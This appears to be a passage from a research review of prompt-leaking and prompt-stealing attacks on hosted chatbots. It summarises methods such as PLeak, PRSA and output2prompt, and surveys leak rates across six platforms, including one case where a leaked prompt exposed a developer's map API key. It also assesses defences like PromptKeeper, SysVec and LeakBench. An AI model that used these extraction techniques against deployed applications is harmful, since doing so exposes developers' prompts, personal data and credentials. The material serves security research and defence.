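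Hui and colleagues tested PLeak on Poe applications whose developers had made the system prompt public, so they could check every result. But a developer who publishes a prompt has little reason to add a defensive instruction. Of the 7,165 Poe applications the researchers examined, 55% had confidential prompts, and some of those are probably harder targets. PLeak worked equally well on the researchers' own application whether its prompt was public or private. This shows that Poe's privacy setting doesn't affect the attack, but developers who keep their prompts private may still defend them better.

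### From token probabilities to ordinary answers

Another line of research tries to calculate the prompt from the model's output. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that these probabilities contain a surprising amount of information about the preceding text. For example, a hidden prompt for a gardening adviser might make "soil" a little more likely even where the model chooses another word.

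The method trains a second model to convert the probabilities back into the prompt. According to the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), small neural networks turn blocks of probabilities into vectors, which a text-generating model processes as if they were words. With Llama 2's chat version, the method recovered 26.6% of short user prompts exactly. But many commercial services don't disclose these probabilities, and an attacker who has to work them out indirectly may need hundreds of thousands of queries for one prompt.

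Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* removed this obstacle in 2024. Their attack, output2prompt, reads only text. It uses T5-base, a 222-million-parameter model whose encoder turns the target's answers into vectors and whose decoder writes a prompt from them.

A standard encoder compares each token with every other token in its input, so n answers of l tokens each require memory proportional to n²l². Because the answers are mostly independent, output2prompt encodes each separately, which reduces the memory to nl². With 64 answers, it makes one sixty-fourth as many comparisons. Encoding the answers separately reduced exact recovery of user prompts from 25.0% to 21.1%, but it let the researchers train a model in four hours on one graphics processor. They used 30,000 user prompts, whereas the probability-based method used two million.

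They needed thousands of system prompts to attack chatbots but knew of no large public dataset. They collected the names and descriptions of 26,000 real GPTs, had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt for each, and used 25,000 of these prompts for training. GPT-3.5 then ran with each prompt and gave 64 short answers: 16 describing itself, 16 questions a user might ask it, 16 situations in which it would be useful, and 16 comparisons with ChatGPT. None of the requests for these answers mentions a system prompt, so a filter for suspicious messages would have little to detect. However, a chatbot that describes itself 16 times may come close to paraphrasing its instructions.

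The attack worked much better on the invented prompts than on real ones:

| Test prompts | Cosine similarity | Word overlap (F1) | Judged likely to give similar outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 99% |
| From real GPTs | 0.90 | 0.38 | 66% |

GPT-4o made the judgements in the last column. GPT-3.5 wrote the first group of test prompts the same way it wrote the training prompts, so they were unusually easy targets. The real prompts give a better idea of the threat, but there were only 29 of them, and the researchers ran them on GPT-3.5 instead of attacking the live chatbots.

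The copies also tended towards the length of the training prompts, about 200 tokens. Prompts averaging 433 tokens were shortened to summaries of about 204, and prompts averaging 108 were padded to about 173. The summaries keep the general meaning but may omit a developer's most valuable rules. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a chatbot that acts as a historian until the user types a secret word, and then becomes a futurist. An attacker who doesn't know the word would recover only the historian instructions.

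A later method, PILS, from *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), uses probabilities, as earlier work did, but combines them over several tokens of the answer. After further training on 50 examples, it scored 0.44 for word overlap on real GPT Store prompts running on Llama 2, compared with 0.36 for output2prompt on GPT-3.5. Both scores are low, and the paper found system prompts much harder to recover than user prompts, probably because developers train chat models not to reveal them.

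*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) trains only a small encoder, which converts the target model's answers into a form from which the same model can generate the prompt. This requires the model's weights, so it wouldn't work on a custom GPT. But companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights of models they also offer online, so an attacker could collect answers from the online service and analyse them with a downloaded copy. Suhail and colleagues' 2026 method needs neither weights nor 64 answers, but they tested it on prompts far shorter than most system prompts.

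### PRSA and PLeak on 100 protected GPTs

Yang and colleagues compared inference with leaking by testing PRSA, PLeak and three other attacks on each of 100 popular GPTs said to have defensive instructions. PRSA worked much as it had on PromptBase, except that the researchers could choose the sample's input and ask the chatbot to describe itself.

| Method | Approach | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
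| PRSA | Inference | 52% |
| output2prompt | Inference | 39% |
| PLeak | Leaking | 31% |
| OPRO | Inference | 16% |
| Sha and Zhang | Inference | 14% |

With 100 GPTs, each rate has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. PRSA is clearly better than OPRO and the attack by Sha and Zhang, but its lead over output2prompt is less certain. Yang and colleagues attribute output2prompt's failures to its training data, which differed from real system prompts.

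Yang and colleagues asked the developers how the prompts could be stolen despite the protections. The developers confirmed that the protections existed but didn't disclose how they worked. The researchers suspect that the instructions stop a chatbot from printing its prompt but allow answers that show what the prompt is for.

The paper also argues that defensive instructions can easily reduce leaking, and PLeak's 31% seems to support this. But Wei and colleagues obtained instructions from 95% of the GPTs they counted as defended. The gap may partly come from different definitions of success, since Yang and colleagues required a working copy. It probably also arises because Wei and colleagues wrote their requests for custom GPTs and revised the ones that failed, whereas PLeak optimised its queries on open models. The 31% is therefore better evidence of how well one automated attack works than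 of how well defensive instructions resist a determined person.

### Global Travel Planner and Math

Yang and colleagues describe two of the 100 GPTs in detail. In both cases, the developers confirmed the stolen prompt and allowed the researchers to publish a working replica.

Global Travel Planner, which had over 10,000 conversations, plans trips and usually answers in Chinese. PRSA was the only method that succeeded in copying it. The copy scored 0.83 for meaning, and it only just passed the thresholds for grammar (0.77 against 0.75) and structure (0.91 against 0.90). The output2prompt method was trained on English and sometimes produced gibberish here. PLeak also failed, with a grammar score of 0.16.

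Math, the GPT with over a million conversations, once ranked third in the store's education category. PRSA again scored well above the thresholds for meaning and grammar. PLeak also counted as successful, although its average scores were below all three thresholds. Its scores varied widely between attempts, so presumably some produced a good copy and others almost nothing.

While attacking Math with PRSA, Yang and colleagues found a feature that Math's public description didn't mention. If a user entered the number 4 in calculator mode, Math began to tell a story illustrated with pictures made of text. OPRO, output2prompt and Sha and Zhang's attack did not reveal it. On the project's website, Yang and colleagues report that the trigger had apparently changed to 6 when they repeated the attack after the developers had moved Math to a new link.

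This result is surprising for an attack based on inference, because an ordinary answer about fractions gives no sign of what happens when someone types 4 in calculator mode. The paper doesn't explain which step revealed the feature. The researchers may have happened to enter the right number, but more likely Math mentioned the feature when they asked it to describe itself. If so, the discovery came more from the chatbot describing its own instructions than from PRSA's analysis of its outputs, which makes it close to a leak.

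The developers' confirmation is valuable because only they could compare the copies with the originals, but it doesn't show how closely the wording matched or whether the copies missed other rules.

### Why leaks often succeed completely or not at all

Most of PLeak's copies of the 100 GPTs either behaved almost exactly like the originals or were very poor. PRSA's scores instead had a single peak, at around 0.8 for meaning.

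The way a language model generates text helps to explain the difference. When asked for its system prompt, a model usually either refuses or starts copying it. Once it has copied the first sentence, it tends to continue to the end, because the rest of the prompt is in its context and each next token is easy to predict. A small difference at the start of the response can therefore determine whether the attacker gets the whole prompt or none of it. The start can also vary between attempts, because models choose tokens partly at random.

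Inference gathers evidence more gradually. Each answer shows something about the chatbot's job, tone or format, so almost any set of answers is enough to make a rough copy. A very good copy is harder to make because some rules seldom affect an answer.

Some leaks are inexact or incomplete. On Poe, 32% of the prompts PLeak recovered weren't exact copies, but the average similarity in meaning between all recovered prompts and the originals was 0.972. If the exact copies each scored 1, the others averaged about 0.91, so most were near misses. The split between full copies and refusals probably depends on defensive instructions, which usually make a chatbot refuse when it doesn't reveal its full prompt. Wei and colleagues also found some GPTs that revealed most of their instructions but left out the defensive part.

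As on PromptBase, many of PRSA's structural scores were close to the required 0.90, so its success rate is sensitive to that threshold. PLeak's scores were mostly far from the thresholds, so its 31% success rate would change less if the thresholds were different.

A full leak is more useful to an attacker than an inferred prompt because it includes the rare rules that inference tends to miss. If the chatbot refuses to reveal its prompt, the attacker can easily tell. An attacker can also try to leak the prompt first and infer it if that fails.

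### Judging success without the original prompt

Researchers can compare a stolen prompt with the real one only when the GPT's developer helps. The large studies therefore rely on indirect checks, some of which are weak.

Wei and colleagues counted a response as valid if it contained the standard sentence that OpenAI puts at the start of every custom GPT's instructions. The presence of that sentence is good evidence that the model was repeating its hidden text. But Yu and colleagues give an example of a response that contained OpenAI's standard opening and stopped before the builder's own instructions. Such a response would pass Wei and colleagues' check without revealing anything of value.

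A second check makes it less likely that the extracted instructions were invented. Wei and colleagues attacked 500 GPTs three times each with different requests, and for 80.5% of the GPTs the results were more than 90% similar on three measures. Invented instructions would be unlikely to match that closely. All three responses could still have omitted the same part.

Wei and colleagues also built copies of 50 GPTs from the instructions they had extracted and asked the copies and the originals the same questions. The average similarity in meaning between a copy's answer and the original's was 0.814, almost as high as the 0.825 between two answers from the same original. However, each copy also had the original's name and description, and the questions were the ones suggested on the original's welcome page. A GPT with only the name and description might have answered them quite well too. Without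 that comparison, it is hard to know how much the stolen instructions contributed.

Yang and colleagues could score their copies of the 100 GPTs without seeing the original prompts, because functional consistency compares only outputs. As on PromptBase, a high score doesn't show that a copy includes the original's rules for unusual situations. A low score is also ambiguous, because an accurately copied prompt may perform badly without the original GPT's files and tools.

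The test on Poe avoids these problems because the prompts were public, so PLeak's 68% is the best-verified result for hosted chatbots. But the test covers only 50 applications, which were probably easier targets than most applications with secret prompts.

### How often people copy GPTs

Yang and colleagues' replicas show that a thief could clone a popular GPT, but not how often this happens. The best available evidence on that comes from Wei and colleagues, who compared the instructions they had extracted from different builders' GPTs. They grouped the instructions by topic and looked for close matches within each group. They found 119 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Only 12 of these also scored above 0.95 on both measures of matching wording, and the researchers describe those 12 as identical.

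Ten of the 12 pairs were no longer accessible in the GPT Store when Wei and colleagues checked. The two that remained both helped people improve their writing. OpenAI may have removed the missing pairs for copying, but builders also withdraw their own GPTs, and many disappear for other reasons. When Ogundoyin and colleagues revisited 16,717 GPTs from an older list, 1,813 (11%) were missing.

Wei and colleagues found 12 pairs in a sample of 10,000 GPTs drawn from a list of 100,000, but they could find a pair only if the sample included both members. If each GPT had a one-in-ten chance of selection, each pair had about a one-in-100 chance, so 12 pairs in the sample would suggest roughly 1,200 in the full list. These would involve at most 2,400 GPTs, or 2.4% of the list. This estimate is rough because Wei and colleagues balanced the sample by popularity instead of drawing it evenly.

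Identical text does not prove theft either. Two builders may have started from the same public template, or one person may have used two accounts. Some instructions are only a few words long, so they can match by chance. But a careful thief would reword the prompt, and an inferred copy is worded differently to begin with, so Wei and colleagues' strictest test would miss both. None of their tests would find a copy run outside the GPT Store.

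Someone copying a GPT may not need to attack it, because leaked system prompts circulate in public collections. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov took their real GPT prompts from one such collection, and *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analyses a corpus of leaked prompts from several repositories.

Copying an ordinary GPT may not have been worth much. Ogundoyin and colleagues suggest that the growth of new GPTs slowed in early 2024 partly because builders had few ways to earn money from them, and anyone who copied one would have had the same problem. The incentive to copy is probably stronger outside the store, where a company can charge customers for a chatbot built on a stolen prompt. However, researchers can't survey those chatbots by searching a public catalogue.

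## A survey of 1,200 hosted applications on six platforms

Most measurements of prompt leaking come from the GPT Store, so they might not apply to platforms that use other companies' models. In June 2026, Yong Yang, the lead author of the PRSA paper, and eight other researchers published a wider survey in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. They tested 200 applications on each of six platforms and concluded that 1,064 of the 1,200 (88.7%) leaked their system prompts. About half of the leaking applications had defensive instructions, which Yang's 2025 paper had described as an easy way to stop such attacks.

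### Choosing and attacking the applications

The six platforms were OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. Applications on the GPT Store and Poe mostly depend on a system prompt. On the other four, developers can also connect tools and set up workflows, which are sequences of steps the application follows.

The researchers used stratified sampling, dividing the applications into groups by popularity, function and category and drawing from each group. A simple random sample would probably have consisted mainly of applications that hardly anyone uses. Because they took 200 applications from every platform, whatever its size, the overall rate of 88.7% is an average across platforms and doesn't estimate the share of all hosted applications that leak.

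The paper describes earlier studies as typically limited to a few hundred applications on one platform. That description leaves out Wei and colleagues' test of 10,000 GPTs, so the survey's main advance is its range of platforms.

To attack the applications, the researchers gathered requests shared in open-source security communities. An automated system sent each request to each application ten times, since a model may refuse once and comply the next time. It cleared the chat history after each session. Anyone could have made the same attempts, because the requests were public and the researchers used only the applications' ordinary chat interfaces.

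### Confirming a leak

The researchers couldn't see the original prompts, so they needed another way to tell real leaks from text the model had made up. If a developer had provided contact details, the researchers sent them the findings and asked whether the output was the system prompt. Otherwise, they looked for a response that appeared with consistent meaning in at least seven of ten runs of the same request. Two researchers then reviewed the logs separately, and a case counted as a leak only if both agreed.

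The seven-in-ten rule probably misses some applications that a real attacker could exploit. A request that extracts the prompt half the time has only a 17% chance of succeeding in at least seven of ten attempts, but a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. Trying several requests gives an application more chances to meet the rule, but an application that leaks only occasionally could still count as safe.

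The survey doesn't report how many leaks developers confirmed. The researchers contacted 368 developers. If each had one leaking application, developers could have confirmed at most 35% of the 1,064 leaks. For at least 696 leaks, the only evidence would then be consistent responses and the reviewers' judgement.

### Leak rates from 81% to 93.5%

The researchers replaced the platforms' names with letters when reporting the results:

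| Platform | Applications that leaked, out of 200 | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% |

With 200 applications per platform, each rate has a margin of error of roughly three to five percentage points. The gap between D and F is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of A, B, C and F could easily change in another sample. Because the platforms are identified only by letter, readers can't check whether applications with tools and workflows leak more often than simpler chatbots.

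The GPT Store's rate in the new survey was at most 93.5%, whichever letter stands for it. Wei and colleagues extracted instructions from 98.9% of the GPTs they tested in 2024, while Ogundoyin and colleagues reported a rate between 92% and 93%. The lower rate in the new survey doesn't necessarily mean that GPTs became safer, because Wei and colleagues revised requests that had failed and didn't require the same request to work seven times.

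### Consistent text is evidence, not proof

Repeated answers can agree without being accurate. A model often makes similar guesses when asked the same question, and an application's name and purpose narrow the possibilities. The maths tutor from earlier might refuse to reveal its prompt but describe itself ten times as a patient teacher who asks questions. The reviewers were meant to catch such cases, but they couldn't see the original prompts either.

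Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested how well agreement between responses indicates a successful extraction by attacking models whose prompts they knew. They sent up to 105 differently worded requests per prompt. A small model compared the responses and estimated how much of the real prompt each one contained. Its high-confidence estimates were right more than 90% of the time for five of the attacked models and 80% of the time for a sixth, Alpaca-7B.

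These results support the survey's general approach, but agreement between different requests is stronger evidence than agreement between repeats of one request. If the wording of a request leads the model to invent something, the same invention could appear in all ten runs, but it would be less likely to reappear if the wording changed.

*Just Ask* (2026), a study of prompt extraction from leading models, also found that agreement between attempts was a good guide to accuracy when the real prompts were available for comparison. The consistency of the extracted text had a correlation of 0.94 with its similarity to the real prompt. However, the paper notes that for hidden prompts, the score measures agreement and not accuracy.

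The survey's main finding would hold even if a fair number of the leaks were mistakes. If a tenth of the 1,064 were invented, about 958 would be real, and the overall rate would still be about 80%. A better check would be to publish test applications with known prompts on all six platforms and see how often the method gave the right answer. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) describes a similar test using four known files uploaded to bots on Poe and another platform, FlowGPT. Requests could expose file data on Poe but not on FlowGPT.

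The survey also doesn't show how complete the leaks were. A response could count as a leak if its meaning was consistent with the prompt, even if it paraphrased the prompt or left parts out. When Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito attacked GPT-4, they recovered at least 90% of the tokens for 86% of prompts, but they recovered every sentence exactly for only 63%.

### What the leaked prompts contained

All the leaked prompts contained instructions for the application's main task, which could help someone copy it. Some also contained information that a competitor wouldn't need but that could harm the developer or the platform. The numbers of applications below are calculated from the percentages in the paper:

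| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | 31 |
| Credentials and other access details | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% | 9 |

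The paper's figures don't seem to support its abstract's claim that leaks "often" expose sensitive information such as keys to outside services. At most about 15% of leaking applications exposed anything beyond their task instructions, and the share is lower if any application fell into more than one of the last five categories. Not all of the 17 applications in the credentials category exposed keys, since the category also includes private service addresses and system identifiers.

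Personal data included names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. A developer might put an email address in a prompt so that the chatbot can offer support, but the reason for including a home address is less clear. Many of the developers who replied to the researchers were surprised that users could extract the prompts, which suggests that some had treated the system prompt as private storage. Some removed personal information after the researchers contacted them.

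Most of the internal rules came from applications on Platform A. They were the platform's own instructions for protecting its model against jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions) and prompt injection. Leaked rules could help attackers attack other applications too, because they show which requests the model is supposed to refuse and why.

The knowledge-base figure covers only material that appeared in the leaked prompts. It doesn't estimate how often an attacker could get files by asking for them separately, which worked on most custom GPTs when Yu and colleagues tried it in 2023. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) also targets tools and knowledge files separately, after attacking the prompts of top-ranked GPTs.

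### The travel planner's map key

One leak came from a popular travel-planning application, which the paper doesn't name. The application used Amap, a Chinese map service, to plan routes. This required an API key, a secret code that identifies the account making a request. The developer had put the key in the system prompt so the model could use it when calling Amap.

Anyone who extracted the prompt therefore also got the key, and could have made requests to Amap on the developer's account. Depending on the account, this could use up a quota or cost the developer money. The researchers reported the problem, and the developer cancelled the key.

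Cancelling the key made any stolen copies useless, but putting a new key in the prompt would recreate the problem. The usual solution is to keep the key on a server that sends the request to the map service and returns only the route to the model. Ogundoyin and colleagues recommend storing sensitive data outside the prompt in this way. An attacker who extracted the prompt might still learn that the application uses Amap, but couldn't use the developer's key elsewhere.

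### Did defensive instructions help?

About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had a defensive instruction in their system prompts. The researchers conclude that such instructions offer limited protection. But the 52% figure can't show how much the instructions helped, because the survey gives no equivalent figure for the 136 applications that didn't leak. The researchers generally couldn't see those prompts. The effect could be anything between these extremes:

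| Share of non-leaking applications with a defensive instruction | Leak rate with an instruction | Leak rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 79% |
| 52% | 89% | 89% |
| All | 80% | 100% |

Defensive instructions would have been associated with more leaks in the first case, made no difference in the middle one and helped in the last. In every case, though, at least 80% of the applications with such instructions leaked. This minimum assumes that the leaks were genuine. If a tenth of them were made up and 52% of the rest came from applications with defensive instructions, the minimum would fall to about 67%, which is still high.

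The true rate could also be higher than the minimum because some applications may have left out the defensive instruction when they leaked their prompts, as some GPTs did for Wei and colleagues. In that case, more than 52% of the leaking applications had such an instruction.

Wei and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison between GPTs with and without defensive instructions. Their percentages imply that 2,050 of the 9,893 GPTs whose instructions they extracted had a defensive instruction and 7,843 didn't. Direct requests worked on 82% of the GPTs with a defensive instruction and on all of those without one. Wei and colleagues never obtained the original text of the other 107 GPTs, but even if none of those had a defensive instruction, direct requests would still have worked on 98.7% of the GPTs without one.

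Defensive instructions therefore seem to stop some simple attacks. But when Wei and colleagues also used disguised and reworded requests, their total for these GPTs rose to at least 95%. The comparison is also not an experiment, and the prompts of developers who add a defensive instruction may differ in other ways.

### The conflict with the 2025 claim

In the PRSA paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that leaking attacks "can be easily mitigated by adding protective instructions". They gave this as one reason to study prompt stealing instead. The 2026 survey has four other authors in common with that paper, but it doesn't explain the change of view.

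The 2025 claim had weak support. One of its two sources was an online collection of defensive instructions. The other, *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), reported that its defences reduced the rate of prompt extraction by almost 71%. But these were specially designed additions to the prompt, such as a decoy for the attacker to find, and the study reported that they worked much better than ordinary defensive instructions. It also found that even GPT-4 was highly vulnerable to the most straightforward requests. The 2026 researchers retested four of the specially designed defences and found that they gave limited protection.

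Yang and colleagues' own experiment gave the claim more support, since PLeak succeeded on only 31% of the 100 defended GPTs. This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey's minimum of 80%, because PLeak is a single automated attack and the 2025 test used a stricter definition of success. An attacker who fails with PLeak can still try the publicly shared requests that the survey used.

Each paper's account of leaking also suits the method it introduces. In 2025, Yang and colleagues presented an attack that doesn't rely on leaking, and in 2026, Yang's team presented a defence against leaking. The later account has better evidence, though, because it rests on many attacks across six platforms.

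No one seems to have published a reply to the survey or repeated it on the same platforms. Other studies from 2026 had similar results, but they tested models rather than large samples of published applications. In controlled experiments, *Just Ask* found that simple instructions not to reveal the prompt gave minimal protection. Adding descriptions of known attack types reduced the quality of the extracted prompts by 18.4%, and no defence stopped every determined attempt. In November, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) reported the figure in its title from a capture-the-flag test, in which the attacker tries to obtain a secret placed in the system prompt.

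## LeakBench: why instructions to keep a prompt secret fail, and what works better

About half of the applications that leaked their prompts in the 2026 survey had a defensive instruction, but the survey couldn't measure how much such instructions help. The same researchers therefore built LeakBench, a benchmark with known system prompts that let them test different defences against the same attacks. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, they report that applications with added instructions remained useful but still leaked their prompts. Replacing the prompt's text with vectors stopped most leaks but made the applications noticeably worse. The researchers' own defence, AREA, keeps the text and adds a few trained vectors. In their tests, it offered the best balance between preventing leaks and keeping applications useful.

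### What LeakBench measures

LeakBench contains 50 task-specific system prompts from public collections. For each model, it has 200 attack queries drawn from security communities, earlier papers and PLeak's published set. It also has about 100 ordinary questions per prompt to check whether a defended application still works properly. The researchers used three small open models: Llama 2 7B (2023), Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Mistral 7B v0.3 (2024). "7B" means the model has about 7 billion parameters, the values it learns in training.

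Two scores measure leakage. For the first, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rates from 1 to 10 how closely each response to an attack matches the real system prompt. For the second, a separate model compares the meaning of the two texts, which catches paraphrases. Two other scores, also from GPT-4.1, measure usability. One rates how well a response follows the system prompt and answers the question, and the other rates how closely it matches the undefended application's response.

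### Adding instructions

The researchers tested defenses that any developer can add to a system prompt as text. These included ordinary defensive instructions and four designs from Liang and colleagues' 2024 study. One design surrounds the prompt with rare, irrelevant words, and another puts a long, meaningless repetition in front of it. The third inserts a decoy prompt for the attacker to find, and the fourth forbids the model to quote more than a short passage.

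All of these defences leave the prompt in the model's context, the text it processes. *You Can't Steal Nothing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes leaks hard to eliminate, because a model that couldn't repeat its context couldn't quote a sentence or summarise a document. Developers instead train models to refuse requests that look like known attacks, so an unfamiliar request may still extract the prompt.

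Cao and colleagues showed that instructions to keep a prompt secret can fail, using an attack that guesses the opening words of the system prompt and gets the model to continue from there. On Llama 3 8B, a plain request for the prompt scored 4.16 out of 10 for leakage, while their attack combined with an older one scored 8.43. Repeating a warning at the end of the prompt lowered the combined attack's score only to 7.85. The attack also extracted system prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5, all leading models in 2024.

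*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (November 2026) found that instructions helped more. Adding one made every attack tested much less effective, but none of these attacks was designed to get past a defence. Together, the two papers suggest that an instruction is worth adding, since it takes almost no effort and stops some attackers, but that it offers little protection against an attacker who adapts to it.

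### Checking the output: PromptKeeper

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, describe a defence that checks each response before the user sees it. Instead of looking for copied sentences, which attackers can disguise, PromptKeeper uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its response:

M = (1/n) Σ log Pr(rᵢ | p, q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the system prompt, q is the user's message, and r₁ to rₙ are the tokens of the response. Copied text is usually easy to predict. M would be about −0.05 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.95, and about −0.69 if it gave every token a probability of 0.5.

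PromptKeeper compares M with the values typical of responses generated with and without the system prompt. If the response seems to reveal the prompt, PromptKeeper discards it and generates another from a dummy prompt, a general instruction of similar length.

Refusing to answer could also reveal information. Jiang and colleagues tested an email assistant whose prompt set a limit of 100 words. An attacker could ask it to repeat guesses at the limit, from 20 to 200, and see which ones it refused. The refusals clustered around the correct number. With the dummy prompt, the assistant repeated correct and incorrect guesses alike.

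Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on 79 real GPT prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B and no defence, responses to extraction attempts had an average similarity of 91.0 to the system prompt. PromptKeeper reduced this to 73.1, about the same as when the model had no system prompt (73.2). An ordinary defensive instruction reduced it only to 90.0, and Jiang and colleagues judged such instructions effective in 18% of cases.

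Another test used output2prompt, which infers a prompt from ordinary answers. Its guesses scored 90.9 without a defence, 85.0 with PromptKeeper and 83.0 when the model had no system prompt. Defensive instructions didn't work in any of these cases.

### Replacing the text with vectors

Another approach is to remove the readable prompt from the context. A language model converts each token into a vector before processing it, using a table called the embedding layer. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) supply vectors directly instead of tokens. Their method, PromptObfuscation, starts with random vectors and adjusts them until the model responds much as it did to the original prompt. Most of the vectors in the resulting "soft prompt" don't correspond to any words.

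Pape and colleagues tested short instructions, such as one to talk like a pirate. When the pirate instruction was in readable text, about 15 of 105 extraction attempts recovered it word for word. No attempt recovered the soft prompt's instructions. Responses from the soft prompt were at least as similar to the original prompt's responses as the original prompt's responses were to one another.

A version of PromptObfuscation that uses ordinary tokens was less secure, since its mostly gibberish text still contained words such as "pirate". Phrases like "pirate accent" could be recovered even from the soft prompt when Pape and colleagues assumed that the attacker had both the vectors and the model's internals, though an attacker using a chatbot normally has neither.

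Cao and colleagues' method, SysVec, removes the prompt more completely. It adds one trained vector to the model's calculations at a middle layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's internal state at that layer, v is the trained vector and α sets its strength. To train v, Cao and colleagues had the model answer 800 questions with and without the system prompt, then adjusted v to make the answers generated with the prompt more likely and those generated without it less likely. On Llama 3 8B, SysVec reduced the leakage score for their strongest attack from 8.43 to 3.56, and for PLeak from 7.53 to 2.02.

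Neither method hides what a prompt does, so an attack like PRSA could still infer a working copy from the outputs.

### The trade-off between secrecy and usefulness

These are LeakBench's results for Llama 3.1 8B. Good defences have low scores in the two leakage columns and high scores in the two usability columns:

| Defence | Leakage (1–10) | Similarity to prompt (0–1) | Usefulness (1–10) | Consistency (1–10) |
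|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defensive instruction | 6.14 | 0.68 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| Random words | 6.02 | 0.72 | 7.13 | 6.88 |
| Repeated prefix | 5.63 | 0.61 | 7.42 | 7.03 |
| Decoy prompt | 6.20 | 0.72 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| Limit on quotation | 7.09 | 0.75 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 0.57 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 0.16 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 0.14 | 4.36 | 5.58 |

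The difference between added text and vectors is very large. The main results show that a lot of leakage remained with the added instructions, but they include no undefended application, so they don't show how much the instructions reduced it.

PromptKeeper did surprisingly badly. On Llama 3.1, it leaked about as much as the added instructions and reduced usefulness by nearly two points, although Jiang and colleagues had found it almost perfect on the same model. It did better on Llama 2 and Mistral, with leakage scores of 2.58 and 2.53, but was even less useful there. The LeakBench paper attributes the loss of usability to open-ended tasks, where normal answers vary too much for PromptKeeper's test to recognise them reliably. Another likely reason is that the test treats an answer that depends on the system prompt as evidence of a leak. A maths tutor's answers are supposed to depend on its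 prompt, so the test may reject answers that follow the prompt as intended.

The vector methods also look worse on LeakBench than in their developers' papers. Cao and colleagues found that SysVec was almost as useful as the original text, but they tested five applications, compared with LeakBench's 50 prompts, and trained each vector on questions written for its application. A vector trained on a limited set of examples can easily miss a rule that those examples don't involve.

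The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PromptObfuscation. The researchers trained its soft prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions about common misconceptions, but tested them on questions specific to each application. Pape and colleagues did the same when they tested a real GPT prompt, but they also recommended using examples that represent the application's actual use. A developer who followed that advice might lose less usability than the table indicates.

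### Attention drift

LeakBench then examined the internals of the three models to see why defensive instructions fail. It focused on attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one.

To generate a token, the model computes a vector q from the text so far and compares it with a vector kᵢ for each earlier token. The comparison gives that token a score:

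zᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

Here d is the length of the vectors. The score is higher when q and kᵢ point in similar directions. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The researchers measured how the weights were divided between the defensive instruction and the attacker's message, using the Defense Attention Ratio:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

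A_def is the average attention weight on a token of the defensive instruction, and A_adv is the average attention weight on a token of the attacker's message. A ratio of 0.5 means the instruction and the message received equal attention per token, and 0.1 means the message received nine times as much per token as the instruction.

LeakBench combined ten system prompts, 200 attacks and 100 defensive instructions, giving 200,000 tests per model. The model's attention tended to shift more towards the attacker's message in successful attacks than in failed ones, starting with the first token of the response. The researchers call this attention drift.

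The shift develops during the attention calculation. The model's internal representations of the two texts were similar in magnitude, and the vectors kᵢ differed only slightly. The first clear gap appeared in the scores. The researchers think this is because q reflects the answer the model is about to give, which usually has more to do with the user's latest message than with a general rule about secrecy. Softmax then widens the gap because it raises e to the power of each score.

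For example, suppose that the defensive instruction and the attacker's message each have 20 tokens. One defensive token scores 2, two of the attacker's tokens score 3, and all the rest score −3. The sums of the exponentials are:

- Defensive instruction: e² + 19e⁻³ ≈ 8.3
- Attacker's message: 2e³ + 18e⁻³ ≈ 41.1

DAR is therefore 8.3 / (8.3 + 41.1), or about 0.17. The attacker's message received almost five times as much attention because it had one more relevant token and its relevant tokens scored one point higher. If the two high-scoring tokens in the attacker's message had scored 4 instead of 3, DAR would have been about 0.07.

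The advantages that the researchers actually measured were much smaller. They approximate the ratio of attention per token as

A_adv / A_def ≈ exp(μ_adv − μ_def) × ρ_adv / ρ_def

where ρ is the share of tokens with scores of zero or more and μ is the average of those scores. In successful attacks on Llama 3.1, 3.58% of the attacker's tokens and 3.31% of the defensive tokens had such scores, with averages of 0.727 and 0.631. The formula then gives 1.10 × 1.08, or about 1.19, which corresponds to a DAR of 0.46. For Mistral, it gives a DAR of about 0.38.

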